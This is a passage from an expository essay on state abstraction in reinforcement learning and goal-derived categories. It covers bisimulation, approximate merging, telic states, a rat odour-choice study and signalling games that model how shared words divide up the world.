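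Abel (2020), in *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, defines a state abstraction as a function that assigns every state to an abstract state. The function partitions the states into groups, and the agent chooses its actions knowing only which group it is in. In one of Abel's examples, an agent has to reach the exit at the far end of a wide hallway. It needs to know how far along the hallway it is but not how close it is to either wall, so it can treat all positions at the same distance from the exit as the same.

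### A cabin with eight states

Suppose a cabin has a fire that may be lit, a lamp that may be on and a door that may be red. These three features are independent, so there are eight states. At each step the agent can light or put out the fire, switch the lamp, repaint the door or wait. Every action always succeeds, and the discount factor γ is 0.9.

If the agent gets a reward of 1 for each step that begins with the fire lit, a state with a fire has a value of 10. A state without one has a value of 9, because the agent needs a step to light it. The lamp and the door change neither these values nor what any action does to the fire, so the agent can merge the eight states into two groups of four. A reward for light also produces two groups, but different ones. The next table adds a third agent, which gets 1 for the fire and another 1 for the lamp. Each row covers two states, one with a red door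 and one without.

| | Value with a reward for warmth | Value with a reward for light | Value with a reward for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire and lamp | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Fire only | 10 | 9 | 19 |
| Lamp only | 9 | 10 | 19 |
| Neither | 9 | 9 | 17.1 |

The third agent needs all four groups because "fire only" and "lamp only" have the same value but require different actions: the agent should switch the lamp on in the first and light the fire in the second. All three agents can ignore the colour of the door.

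The ugly duckling theorem gives all sets of objects equal weight. For an agent that wants warmth, however, the reward and the transitions single out one division, between states where the fire is lit and states where it isn't, so the agent doesn't need to be told that "fire lit" is a feature.

An agent's categories depend on which differences matter to its goal, but not on which side of a difference it prefers. An agent rewarded when the fire is out would form the same two groups of situations as one rewarded when it is lit. Similarly, someone who fears dogs and someone who likes them both need to tell dogs from other animals, though they may respond to dogs differently.

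### Strict and loose criteria

In the cabin, it is easy to see which states the agent can merge. *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) gives five criteria for merging states in general, and *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* (Walsh, Li and Littman) summarises what an agent can still do under each. The table lists them from the finest grouping to the coarsest. Q-learning, which appears in the table, is a standard method in which an agent revises its estimates of action values after every step.

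| Merge states that share | What the agent keeps | What it may lose |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards and transitions between groups | Accurate predictions of reward for any sequence of actions | Details that never affect reward |
| Action values under every policy | The value of every action, whatever the agent does later | Which group comes next |
| Optimal action values | An optimal policy, which Q-learning will find | When the rewards arrive |
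| The best action and its value | An optimal policy, which planning will find | The values of worse actions; Q-learning may never settle |
| The best action | The right action for each group | How good each state is; planning and Q-learning can both go wrong |

A grouping that meets one criterion also meets all the looser ones below it.

The first and third criteria differ over timing. Suppose one stove gives 9 units of heat now and another gives 10 units one step later, and the agent can do nothing with either stove except light it. With a discount factor of 0.9, both are worth 9. An agent that merges them will still act well, but it cannot predict when it will be warm. If it became less patient, it would have a reason to separate them again.

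Walsh and colleagues use a small grid world to show how the looser criteria differ. The agent has to reach a goal square, but it can also waste a turn changing a colour, with a penalty that depends on the current colour. Under the criterion of optimal action values, the agent must track the colour because it affects how bad that action is. If only the best action and its value matter, the agent can ignore the colour.

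An agent can merge states that share a best action, and *State Abstraction Discovery from Irrelevant State Variables* proposes a way to find such groupings in one task and reuse them in similar ones. But merging can mislead an agent that has to choose between the merged states, because it hides differences in how good they are. Suppose a cold walker can reach either of two huts. In both, the best action is to light the stove, but one stove gives 10 units of heat and the other gives 2. The hut with the better stove is slightly further away, and the extra walk uses up 1 unit of heat. A walker who has merged the huts expects the average, 6 units, from either, so they go to the nearer one and get 2 units instead of 9.

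### Bisimulation

The strictest criterion in the table is bisimulation. Two states are bisimilar if every action brings the same reward in both and leads to each group of bisimilar states with the same probability. This definition refers to itself, but an agent can still find the groups by starting with all the states in one group and splitting a group only when its states violate the definition.

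For the agent that wants both warmth and light, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Put all eight states in one group.
2. Split them by immediate reward, which gives a group worth 2 (fire and lamp), a group worth 1 (only one of them) and a group worth 0 (neither).
3. Check where each action leads. In the middle group, switching the lamp leads from "fire only" to the best group but from "lamp only" to the worst, so split that group.
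4. Check again. No further split is necessary, and four groups remain.

Dharmakīrti grouped things by their effects and then had to explain when two effects count as the same. In state abstraction, this regress ends at the rewards, which are numbers that can be checked for equality. But the procedure also relies on transition probabilities, which do not depend on what the agent wants.

Those probabilities have to be exactly equal, which is a weakness. Suppose an agent has one match. With dry wood it has a 90 percent chance of lighting a fire, and with damp wood an 80 percent chance. A fire gives a reward of 1 at every step forever, while a failed attempt leaves the agent with nothing. Dry and damp wood are not bisimilar, and would not be even if their chances differed by only one in a million.

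*Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes* (Ferns, Panangaden and Precup, 2004) replaced this yes-or-no test with a distance between states. For any two states, each action has a weighted sum of two differences, one in immediate reward and one in the probabilities of the next states. The distance is the largest of these sums. The difference in probabilities is found by moving probability between next states until one distribution matches the other. Each move is measured as the amount of probability moved multiplied by the distance between the two states involved, and the difference is the smallest possible total.

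With γ at 0.9, a natural choice of weights is 0.1 for rewards and 0.9 for transitions. The distance between a burning fire and a dead one is then 1, the maximum. Dry and damp wood bring the same immediate reward, but a tenth of the probability has to move a distance of 1 to turn one's transitions into the other's, so their distance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Ferns and colleagues proved that, with these weights, two states' optimal values differ by at most ten times their distance, which is 0.9 for dry and damp wood. Their optimal values, 8.1 and 7.2, differ by exactly that amount.

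### Approximate merging

An agent can therefore merge states that are only nearly alike, at some cost. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, worked out how large that cost can be. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the agent merges two states only if their optimal action values differ by at most ε for every action. If it then plans as though the merged states were identical, it loses at most

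2ε/(1 − γ)²

compared with an optimal policy. With γ at 0.9 this is 200ε, so if ε is 0.01 the agent loses at most 2 out of a possible 10. Once ε reaches 0.05, the limit is 10 and the guarantee is empty. This is a worst case. Merging dry and damp wood, whose values differ by 0.9, does no harm at all if the agent never has to choose between them.

With approximate merging, the goal also no longer determines where the boundaries go. Suppose three states are worth 5.0, 5.1 and 5.2 whatever the agent does in them, and the agent may merge states whose values differ by at most ε = 0.1. It may merge the middle state with either neighbour, but not with both, and the reward doesn't favour either choice. The agent could instead divide the scale into fixed intervals, as one of the methods in Abel's dissertation does, but then two states with almost identical values may fall into different intervals.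 So even someone who knew an agent's goal exactly might be unable to predict the boundaries of its categories.

### When the reward changes

An agent that has merged states for one goal may be unable to pursue another. Suppose the agent in the cabin has learned to distinguish only "fire lit" from "fire out", and the reward then switches from warmth to light. Its actions can depend on the fire but not on the lamp. If the lamp is equally likely to be on or off at the start, it remains so at every later step, whatever policy the agent follows, and the agent's expected total reward is 5. For an agent that could see the lamp, it would be 9.5, the average of 10 and 9.

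The agent can still recover, because it can now tell from the reward whether the lamp is on. If it remembers its last reward, it can work out which of two situations it was in and start to separate them. But it has to learn this distinction from new experience, since its old groups did not record it. The landscapers with categories like "street tree" did not have this problem, because they had kept the botanical distinctions as well.

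To prepare an agent for new tasks, Walsh and colleagues suggest having it solve several sample tasks and keep every feature that mattered in at least one. An agent that had practised both the warmth and light tasks would keep four groups, and it could learn either task without missing anything it needed. It would still ignore the door, so it would be unprepared if someone later asked for a red one. Agents with many goals may therefore need categories that no single goal would require.

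Talvitie, Wolfe and Singh point out in *Building Incomplete but Accurate Models* that an agent that wants to predict only certain features will generally have to make finer distinctions than the ones it cares about. If the cabin had a woodshed, for example, an agent whose only goal was warmth would still have to distinguish a full shed from an empty one, because the fire will need more wood.

### Categories based on utility

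In *Utility-Based Abstraction and Categorization* (1993), Horvitz and Klein made an early explicit proposal that categories should depend on what an agent stands to gain or lose. They group situations by the usefulness, or utility, of each available action. An agent can treat two situations as the same if no action's utility differs between them by more than a tolerable amount.

One hypothetical example is a robot that collects rubbish in a university department. It can recharge while looking around, beep to ask people where the rubbish is, wander about noting rubbish, or gather it. Its designers want it to recognise as few kinds of place as possible. They score every action in six kinds of place for efficiency and quietness, then combine the scores with weights of 0.9 for efficiency and 0.1 for quietness. With these weights, they decide to treat classrooms, offices and hallways as one kind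 of place.

The robot then disrupts several classes, so the designers reverse the weights. The new categories are offices, restrooms and classrooms; stairways and hallways; and closets. The scores for beeping help explain the change. Beeping scores 0.8 for efficiency in both a hallway and a classroom, but its quietness score is 0.8 in the hallway and 0.1 in the classroom. Reversing the weights therefore leaves its utility in the hallway at 0.80 but lowers its utility in the classroom from 0.73 to 0.17.

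In this example, the robot's categories change while the building and the robot's abilities stay the same, as the boundary claim describes. But Horvitz and Klein invented the example, so it shows what a designer could do, not what people or animals do. They also applied their program to diseases of the lymph nodes, using a model with 3,600 possible outcomes. The program kept HIV separate when grouping diseases, but put it with many infectious and benign conditions when grouping treatments. Horvitz and Klein believed that many common-sense categories also rest on similar utilities, though they offered no psychological evidence.

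### Leaving obstacles out of a mental maze

There is some evidence that people simplify situations to suit their goals. In *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, Ho, Abel and colleagues (2022) asked 161 people to steer a blue dot to a goal through 12 on-screen mazes, each with seven fully visible obstacles. After each maze, participants rated how aware they had been of every obstacle.

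The researchers had predicted these ratings with a model of an ideal planner that is penalized for every obstacle it keeps in mind. A maze with seven obstacles has 128 possible simplified versions, each keeping a different subset of the obstacles. For each version, the model finds the best plan, tests it in the real maze, and scores it by subtracting 1 for every step taken and 1 for every obstacle considered. Considering an obstacle therefore improves the score if it shortens the route by more than one step. The researchers sorted all 84 obstacles by whether the model gave them more than a 50 percent chance of inclusion, and again by whether people's average awareness of them was above the midpoint. The two sortings had an association of 0.52, where 0 would mean no association and 1 perfect agreement.

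To check that people weren't simply noticing obstacles near their path, Ho and colleagues built mazes in which some obstacles were far from the best route but important for choosing it. Seventy-eight people went through these mazes and then said which of two obstacles had been there. The model predicted how accurate their answers were and how confident they felt.

Two further groups answered the same questions without having planned a route. In one, 88 people looked at the same patterns while doing an unrelated task, and in the other, 80 people followed a trail of crumbs along an earlier participant's path. The model still helped predict the planners' memories after the researchers controlled for these two groups' answers. In another version, obstacles stayed hidden until people moved the mouse over them, and people tended to uncover the ones the model picked out.

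The results fit the selection claim well. Ho and colleagues compare these simplified mazes to Barsalou's ad hoc categories. The results are weaker evidence about the categories people keep, because each maze was new and nobody needed to remember it for long. The start, goal and obstacles all changed from one maze to the next, so the study compared relevant obstacles with irrelevant ones and did not give people different goals in the same maze. The model also does not merge states. Someone who ignores an obstacle still distinguishes every position in the maze and leaves out only the fact that the obstacle would block them.

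### Models that predict only what matters

Some researchers have built the same idea into artificial agents. An agent that plans with a model of its surroundings repeatedly revises its estimate of each state's value by adding the reward the model predicts to the discounted value of the states it predicts next. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) treats two models as equivalent if they lead to the same revisions for a chosen set of policies and value estimates. In the cabin, a model that predicts the fire correctly but always predicts a red door is as good as a perfect one, as long as the agent's estimates do not depend on the door. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) contrasts this with classical methods, which do not take the model's purpose into account and may spend effort on irrelevant details.

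In more recent work on goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, an agent uses a single policy for many goals, each given as a description of the state it should reach. Researchers then have to decide how the agent should represent the goals themselves and when it may treat two of them as the same.

In *Dual Goal Representations*, Park, Mann and Levine (2025) represent a goal by how long it takes to reach from each state. If we ignore the door, the goal of having both fire and lamp takes two steps from "neither", one from "fire only", one from "lamp only" and none from "fire and lamp", so its representation is (2, 1, 1, 0). The goal of having only the fire is represented as (1, 0, 2, 1). They proved that such a list contains enough information for an optimal policy. They also proved that, under certain assumptions, two views of the same underlying state that differ only in noise, such as flicker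 in a camera image, get the same list. The method improved performance on 20 simulated tasks.

These lists depend on what the agent can do and how long it takes, not on what it currently wants. If every state is a possible goal and the agent can repaint the door, the door's colour matters again. The representation leaves out much less than it could if the agent had only one goal.

A representation can discard information that an agent needs to choose its actions. Hyeon, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Sufficient Goal Representations*, give the example of an agent on a line of whole numbers that can move one step left or right. If the agent represents a goal only by its distance, it can predict the goal's value perfectly, but it cannot tell whether a goal one step away is to the left or the right, so it cannot know which way to move. "Fire only" and "lamp only" raised the same problem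 for the agent that wanted both. The lists of Park and colleagues avoid this problem because they include distances from every state. In simulated tasks with cubes, Hyeon and colleagues found that agents succeeded much more often with representations learned from choosing actions than with ones learned from predicting value.

*DAGR* (2026) also lets the representation of a goal depend on the agent's current state, so that it can reflect which parts of the goal still require action. For example, if the fire is already burning, only the lamp still requires action.

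In *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?* (September 2026), Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues cast doubt on how much any of this matters for navigation. They used simulated mazes in which they could calculate distances exactly, and replaced the learned lists with exact ones. This made no reliable difference in six of nine comparisons, helped in two and hurt in one. They then corrupted the exact lists for one large maze until the order of distant goals was partly reversed. The success rates of two learning methods fell by only 5.1 and 6.4 percentage points, and neither drop was statistically reliable.

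Changing how the agent represented its own position had a much larger effect. Sakib and colleagues used a fixed random formula to compute 256 extra numbers from the agent's coordinates, which made nearby positions look more different. With one of the learning methods, the success rate in the large maze rose from 32 to 84 percent. The agent benefited from distinguishing situations more finely, and the extra numbers did not depend on its goal. The study covers only navigation with known coordinates, where there is little irrelevant detail to remove, so merging situations may still help an agent that learns from cluttered images. But a proof that an agent can safely ignore a distinction does not show that ignoring it will make learning easier.

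### Merged states and concepts

A merged state resembles a concept because it lets an agent apply what it learned in one situation to another. But it groups whole situations, whereas a concept groups things within them. Suppose the cabin has three fireplaces and any one of them can keep it warm. If the agent cares only about whether the cabin is warm now, it can group seven of the eight combinations of lit and unlit fireplaces together. Nothing in that group stands for a fireplace, so the agent could not use it to recognise a campfire in the forest as the same kind of thing, as someone with the concept "fire" could.

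Abel treats simple grouping as a starting point and leaves abstractions that can express features and objects to later work. Some other models describe the world as objects that belong to classes, but the agent is given those classes at the start. Telic states, which Amir, Niv and Langdon derive from the goal itself, group whole courses of experience rather than things. No state is a better example of its group than another, though a measure of the distance between states, like that of Ferns and colleagues, could supply something like typicality.

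The theory does help with the blanket and the dog, which an agent with the three goals in the first table had no reason to tell apart. Suppose each state is a night spent beside one of the six objects. If the blanket and the dog give the same warmth and respond in the same way to everything the agent does, the agent can merge the two states. But the dog, unlike the blanket, may leave during the night. This gives the states different transition probabilities, so even an agent that wants only warmth has a reason to distinguish them.

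## Telic states: deriving an agent's states from its goal

An agent that merges states needs some states to begin with, and in standard reinforcement learning a designer supplies them along with the rewards. In *States as goal-directed concepts*, Amir, Niv and Langdon instead start with the agent's goal and derive its states from it.

In *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025) argue that a person or animal typically has no single true set of states. Someone crossing a busy road needs to know where the crossing is and what the signal shows, while someone hailing a taxi there needs to know which vehicles are taxis and whether they are free. They think that even the physicist's notion of a state reflects a purpose, because a pendulum's angle and speed are the facts one needs to predict and control it.

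They take Dharmakīrti as their philosophical model and, citing Dunne, read him as a theorist of goals. In their example, a thirsty person groups various objects as "cups" because each can help to quench the thirst, not because the objects are fundamentally similar. But thirst alone doesn't explain this grouping, since a tap or a pair of cupped hands would also help and we don't call those cups. Thirst explains a broader category like "things to drink from", and something else has to narrow it down to cups.

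### From experiences to telic states

The definition has five steps:

1. An experience is a finite sequence of observations and actions, such as seeing a cold hearth, lighting a fire, feeling warm and sitting down.
2. An experience distribution gives the probability of each possible experience. Someone who lights damp wood, for example, will probably end up warm but may not.
3. A goal is a preference ordering over these distributions.
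4. An agent is indifferent between two distributions if it likes each at least as much as the other.
5. A telic state is a class of distributions among which the agent is indifferent.

Amir and colleagues illustrate this with a walk to the park. Someone who only wants to get there can treat all six routes as equivalent, so there is one telic state. If they also want coffee on the way, the same six routes divide into two telic states, those that pass their favourite café and those that don't.

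The example uses single routes for simplicity, but the theory ranks distributions, which lets it cover more goals. Suppose someone likes surprises and would rather toss a coin between two films than choose either. An agent that maximises expected reward cannot have this preference, because the coin toss is worth the average of the two films, which can't be more than the better one is worth. The theory can rank the coin toss first, and it can also represent the goal of maximising expected reward.

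Telic states form a partition only if indifference is transitive, meaning that an agent indifferent between A and B, and between B and C, is also indifferent between A and C. The papers present this as a consequence of the definition, but it holds only if the agent's preferences are consistent, and people sometimes prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. *States as goal-directed concepts* attributes such cycles to chance, since people choose by sampling from the distributions. This explanation is workable, because there are sets of three dice with the same average in which the first beats the second more often than not, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first. Someone who compared single rolls could therefore choose in a cycle while having no preference among the dice.

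An agent can have infinitely many telic states if every difference in probability matters to it. A walker who chooses at random between a café route and another route can vary the chance of coffee by changing the odds of taking each. If a higher chance is always better, a 50 percent chance and a 51 percent chance are different telic states, and so is every chance in between. Amir, Langdon and Tiomkin (2024), in *Learning telic-controllable state representations*, therefore let the agent ignore differences up to some tolerance. But small differences can add up to a large one, so the agent may be indifferent between A and B and between B and C, yet still prefer C to A. As with approximate merging of states, the goal then no longer determines where the boundaries fall.

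### Learning as a change of policy

A policy here gives the probability of each action after everything the agent has experienced so far, because there are no states yet for it to depend on. The environment likewise gives the probability of each observation. Multiplying these probabilities along a sequence gives the probability of the whole experience. If the environment stays fixed, each policy produces one experience distribution and so belongs to one telic state. An agent learns by changing its policy until the policy belongs to a telic state the agent prefers.

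To measure how far it has to go, the theory uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two distributions, P and Q, over experiences h:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(h) log₂(P(h)/Q(h))

The "telic distance" from a policy to a telic state is the smallest divergence between any distribution P in that state and the distribution Q that the policy produces. Suppose a camper's habits keep them warm on 50 percent of nights, and they want to be warm on 80 percent. The distance is 0.8 log₂(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 log₂(0.2/0.5), or about 0.28 bits. If they improve to 70 percent, it falls to 0.04. The distance also determines how quickly the chance of reaching the goal by luck shrinks. Over a long run of nights, the chance that someone with the old habits is warm on 80 percent of them falls by about 18 percent with each extra night.

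The agent learns by repeating two steps:

1. Find the distribution in the desired state that is closest to what the current policy produces.
2. Change the policy a little, so that it is more likely to produce that distribution.

Amir and colleagues apply this method to a choice between two levers. Suppose the left lever wins 80 percent of the time and the right lever 20 percent, and the agent starts by pulling each equally often. If it wants to win every time, the closest distribution in the desired state contains only wins, of which 80 percent come from the left lever. To match it, the agent would pull the left lever 80 percent of the time. As Amir and colleagues note, people often behave similarly in experiments, choosing each option about as often as it wins, although they would win more by always choosing the better one. With these numbers, though, the agent matches people only if it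 stops after one full update. A second update would raise the share of left pulls to 94 percent, and further updates would move it towards 100 percent.

An agent that has to remember its entire past gains little from having states. Amir and colleagues therefore let it estimate which telic state its past belongs to and act on that estimate alone. They acknowledge that this discards information that may affect what happens next.

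In the cabin, having only the fire and having only the lamp are equally good for an agent that wants both, but they call for different actions. Bisimulation would put these two situations in separate states. But if the agent ranks experiences by how much of what it wants they have contained so far, both situations belong to the same telic state, and the agent can't tell which action to take.

### Fine distinctions and costly changes

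The 2024 paper adds a limit on how much an agent can change its behaviour at once. It measures each change by the divergence between the new policy and the old one, which may not exceed a fixed number of bits. A set of telic states is "telic-controllable" if the agent can reach each of them from its default policy through a finite number of such changes.

In the paper's example, an agent starts at 0 on a line and takes 30 random steps. Its policy consists of the average and the spread of its steps, which by default are 0 and 1. The agent wants to finish between 1 and 3, where there might be food, and not between −3 and −1, where there might be an unpleasant puff of air. With a tolerance of 0.1, it has three telic states:

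- Policies that are more likely to end at the food than at the air puff, by at least 10 percentage points.
- Policies that are more likely to end at the air puff, by the same margin.
- All the policies in between, including the default.

(These fixed bands avoid the problem of indifference that does not carry over.)

The agent can change its policy by up to 1 bit per time step, which is at first enough to reach all three states. Amir and colleagues then move the centre of the food region from 2 to 2.5, which puts the food state, the best of the three, out of reach. Their algorithm finds the policy closest to the food state that is still within the 1-bit limit, and inserts a new telic state around it. The agent moves to this intermediate state, takes the policy there as its new default, and can then reach the food state with a second change.

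The example shows how the procedure works, but its printed numbers are inconsistent. The intermediate policy averages 1.37 per step, which over 30 steps would take the agent to about 41, far beyond the food.

The trade-off is plausible. An agent with a large tolerance has little to keep track of, but it must change its behaviour a great deal before the result counts as better. Reducing the tolerance lets smaller changes count as improvements, but the agent then has to make finer distinctions. So an agent's categories may depend on how easily it can change its habits as well as on what it wants.

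The algorithm also changes the goal. The agent was previously indifferent between the intermediate policies and others in the same state, but now it ranks them separately. Amir and colleagues think this partly explains where goals come from, since an agent can prefer goals that give it states it can manage. In their chess example, a player in the opening does better to aim at developing pieces and controlling the centre than at checkmate, because nobody can plan that far ahead.

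Controllability may help explain how people choose intermediate goals, but it can't be the whole explanation. An agent that is indifferent to everything has only one telic state, which it never has to leave, so its states are always controllable. If controllability were all that mattered, the best goal would be to want nothing. Amir and colleagues recommend controllable goals only when other things are equal, and those other things presumably include what the agent already wants.

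### The rat study

*States as goal-directed concepts* applies the theory to rats performing a well-studied task. On each trial, a rat smelled one of three odours and then poked its nose into the left or right well for sugar water. One odour meant that only the left well would give sugar water, another that only the right would, and the third that either would. In each block of trials, one well gave a larger amount than the other or gave it sooner. The researchers changed these conditions between blocks without signalling the change to the rat.

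Amir, Niv and Langdon assumed that each rat's goal had the form

g = β₁(big − small) + β₂(short − long) + β₃(right − left)

The first bracket contains the number of big rewards minus the number of small ones, the second compares short and long delays, and the third compares pokes to the right and left. The weights β₁, β₂ and β₃ set how much each difference counts towards the score. For each rat, the researchers chose the weights that gave its behaviour the highest average score per trial, requiring the squares of the weights to add up to 1. As a baseline, they fitted weights to simulated rats that faced the same odours and reward rules but chose left or right at random.

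The real rats had significantly larger weights on amount and delay than the simulated ones, but not on side. They also scored higher than the simulated rats when the researchers used the fitted weights, but not when they used random weights.

This is reasonable evidence that the rats' choices brought them larger and earlier rewards, as one would expect of trained rats. It is much weaker evidence of how they represented the task, because the weights only summarise their behaviour. The score is a weighted sum, so the best weights are the average differences, scaled to the required length. For example, if a rat averages 0.3 more big rewards than small ones per trial, 0.4 more short delays than long ones, and equal numbers of pokes to each side, its weights are 0.6, 0.8 and 0. Two rats with the same average differences get the same weights, even if one distinguishes all three odours and the other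 doesn't.

The result for side is also less informative than it looks. The better well changed sides from block to block, so a rat that followed the reward would go left and right about equally often. If some rats favoured the left and others the right, their weights would tend to cancel in the average.

The fitted goals raise a further problem for treating telic states as concepts. In the study, two histories of the same length belong to the same telic state if they have the same score. For the rat with weights of 0.6 and 0.8, a history with four extra big rewards scores 2.4, and so does one with three extra short delays. The rat might like the two equally and still distinguish a bigger reward from a quicker one. A telic state can therefore group experiences that are equally good for different reasons, whereas Dharmakīrti grouped things that have the same wanted effect.

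To find out what the rats did represent, researchers have to test different representations against the rats' choices. Song, Takahashi and colleagues, including Niv and Langdon, had already done this with 22 rats on the same task in *Minimal cross-trial generalization in learning the representation of an odor-guided choice task* (2022). A well gave the same reward whether the rat had been directed there or had chosen it freely, so a rat could use what it learned on directed trials when it next had a free choice.

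Song and colleagues compared a model that shares this learning across odours with one that learns about each odour separately. The separate model predicted the rats' choices far better overall, and did worse for only one rat. The number of rewarded directed trials since a rat's last wrong free choice also made no detectable difference to whether its next free choice was right.

A rat that cares only about amount and delay has no reason to value the same reward differently after a different odour, and the fitted goals contain no term for odour. Yet most of the rats kept apart experiences that such a goal would group together. This is awkward for the claim in *States as goal-directed concepts* that state representations are "fully goal dependent", but it does not refute the theory. The rats had to attend to the odours to know which wells would give a reward, and Song and colleagues calculated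 that grouping these experiences would have earned them only about 0.05 extra drops per trial. The rats may therefore have had too little to gain from grouping them, even though their goal allowed it.

Song and colleagues also mention contrary evidence from experiments on "acquired equivalence", in which animals learn that two signals are followed by the same thing, such as food. If one signal later comes before an electric shock, the animals also show fear of the other. They seem to have grouped the signals by a shared consequence and kept the grouping when the consequence changed. This fits the learning claim well, but showing that the goal mattered would require a comparison with consequences the animals did not care about.

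### What the theory takes as given

The theory starts from a fixed set of possible observations and actions. In the rat study these included "left odour", "big amount" and "right poke". Each is already a category, because the analysis counts every sniff of the left odour, for example, as the same observation even though no two sniffs are identical.

*States as goal-directed concepts* acknowledges that this "shifts the burden" from explaining states to explaining perceptions and movements. It suggests that goals may explain those too, and cites research on "motivated perception", the influence of people's wants on what they see. Goals may well have some influence there, but deriving "left odour" from a goal similarly would require preferences over still finer observations, which would need an explanation in turn. At some point the agent must simply respond to certain things in the same way,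 as Quine argued about the inborn sense of similarity.

A goal can also contain a category. Amir and colleagues usually describe a goal by a set of desired experiences, such as all the paths that lead out of a maze. As with wanting to be warm again, those experiences have to count as the same kind of success before the theory can derive any telic states. The derivation adds little, since a telic state is just a level in the agent's ranking. The substantive claim is that agents actually organise their experience by these levels, and that claim needs evidence.

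The agent also needs a model of its environment to work out which experiences a policy will produce. Amir and colleagues assume the agent has such a model and leave aside how it acquires one. They add that the model will usually be imperfect, so the agent's telic states only approximate the ones its goal implies.

The model may be a bigger gap in the theory than this suggests. In the theory, the next observation can depend on the agent's whole past, and no two pasts are exactly alike. Quine's argument therefore applies here too. Any model an agent could learn from experience must already group some pasts together, and the theory doesn't derive those groups from the goal. The 2025 paper partly accepts this, saying that the causal structure of the world constrains how an agent constructs its telic states.

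Amir and colleagues predict that an agent with telic states would learn some tasks faster than a standard learner. Suppose a rat gets food only after visiting several places in order, each within a certain time of the last. A standard learner would need a huge number of states to record where the rat has been and when. An agent with telic states could group all the successful sequences together and ignore everything else. This assumes that the agent represents its goal in enough detail. If the goal is only "food", the agent still has to discover which sequences produce it, which is the hard part of the task.

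They also expect two hand movements towards the same button to look different in brain areas that handle movement and more alike in areas that handle concepts. The function account might predict this too, because both movements press the button. A sharper test would keep the movements and their effects the same and change only what the person wants.

### From telic states to "fire"

Telic states group whole experiences rather than objects. *States as goal-directed concepts* uses the concept "fire" as an example. To form that concept from a telic state, an agent would have to work out which part of a warm evening produced the warmth.

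The agent could perhaps compare evenings that differ in only one respect. If removing the fire moves the evening to a less desirable telic state, the fire matters to the goal. But to make this comparison, the agent must already be able to distinguish the fire from the hearth, the smoke and the chair beside it, and to treat it as something that can be present or absent. The theory does not yet explain how the agent does this.

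Even then, the desire for warmth would lead at most to "things that warm me", a goal-derived category like Barsalou's, which the theory describes well, and not to the concept of fire. To form that concept, the agent would need some further reason to group the campfire with a candle, which gives hardly any warmth, rather than with the dog.

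## How shared words reflect both similarity and need

Talking to other people may supply such a reason. A shared word has to serve speakers with different goals, so no one person's goal decides what it covers. One speaker may want warmth, another may want light, and a parent may want to keep a child from being burned by a campfire or a candle.

Shared words are also a good test of how much goals matter, because researchers can measure how easily people tell two things apart and estimate how often they need to talk about each. But the study of household containers showed that vocabularies are better evidence about the categories a community shares than about one person's concepts.

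### A game with two words

In 1969 David Lewis described a signalling game in which a sender sees the state of the world and sends a signal, and a receiver, who sees only the signal, chooses an act. Both get a payoff if the act suits the state. *Evolving Perceptual Categories* (O'Connor 2014) uses a later version by Gerhard Jäger, in which an act that nearly suits the state earns a partial payoff. If there are fewer signals than states, some signals have to cover several states.

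Suppose two people share a mountain hut. One reads the thermometer and calls out "brisk" or "bitter", and the other fetches firewood. There are seven equally common kinds of night, numbered by how many kilograms of wood they require. The cost to both players is the square of the error, so bringing 2 kilograms too much or too little costs 4. At first the receiver brings 1 kilogram for "brisk" and 2 for "bitter". The players then adjust to each other:

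1. The sender uses whichever word brings the closer amount, which means "brisk" for night 1 and "bitter" for the rest.
2. The receiver starts to bring the average amount that each word's nights require, 1 and 4.5 kilograms.
3. Night 2 is now closer to "brisk", so the sender moves it there. The receiver changes to 1.5 and 5 kilograms.
4. The sender moves night 3 as well, and the receiver changes to 2 and 5.5. After that, neither can do better by changing alone.

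The average cost is now 1 per night. With a single word, the receiver would do best to bring 4 kilograms every night, at an average cost of 4.

The sender's final rule is a Voronoi tessellation, which assigns each state to the nearest of several points, here the receiver's two amounts. Jäger showed that, in a standard model of evolution, populations return to divisions of this kind after a small disturbance. O'Connor mentions that Elliott Wagner later found exceptions, though these seem less likely when there are many states.

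If the receiver had started with 6 and 7 kilograms, the boundary would have settled between nights 4 and 5, which works just as well. So even when the goal and the similarities are fixed, part of a boundary can depend on convention.

In the next table, the players need to do different things. Undrained pipes burst on the two coldest nights, and draining them on other nights is wasted effort. Snow packs well enough for a wall only near freezing, on nights 3 to 5, because milder nights bring rain and colder ones bring powder.

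| What the receiver has to decide | Nights for one word | Nights for the other |
|---|---|---|
| How much firewood to fetch | 1–3 | 4–7 |
| Whether to drain the pipes | 1–5 | 6–7 |
| Whether to build a snow wall | 1, 2, 6, 7 | 3–5 |

The seven temperatures are the same in every row, so the similarities between the nights don't change. Only the payoffs move the boundary, and in the last row they group the mildest nights with the coldest.

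### Payoffs and property clusters

In these games, the distance between two states depends only on payoffs. If the same acts have the same payoffs in both, they count as one state in the model, however different they are in other ways. O'Connor also applies the game within a single animal, with perceptual experience as part of the signal and behaviour as the act. She concludes that animals should evolve to group states that call for the same act.

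O'Connor (2019), in *Games and Kinds*, argues similarly against the view that words track clusters of properties, like those in Boyd's account of natural kinds. She gives two ways words can fail to track them. A word may respect the structure of the properties but still have a conventional boundary, as "brisk" does. More seriously, words help people act successfully, and when success depends on something other than the clusters, we should not expect words to follow them. She questions the assumption that a cluster of properties leads straightforwardly to successful generalisation. She notes that defenders of clusters can still fall back on "promiscuous realism", the view that the world supports many legitimate ways of sorting things.

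This is a strong objection to the claim that ordinary words generally track clusters. It has less force against Boyd, who was mainly concerned with categories that support induction.

Payoffs and similarities lead to the same categories when similar things call for similar acts and different things call for different ones. Similar things often do call for similar acts. In O'Connor's example, a vervet monkey should respond to a leopard 20 feet away just as it would to one 21 feet away. Different things less reliably call for different acts, since the same escape may work against both leopards and human hunters. Colour vision fits this pattern, because surfaces that reflect light almost identically look alike, but so do some that reflect it very differently.

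O'Connor therefore rejects both the view that perceptual categories simply copy the world and the view that they have little to do with it. The games can't show how often real payoffs follow real similarities, because the modeller chooses the payoffs. In the hut example, the payoffs reflect what the players want, but in the evolution of perception they reflect goals only in the extended sense.

### Categories as compression

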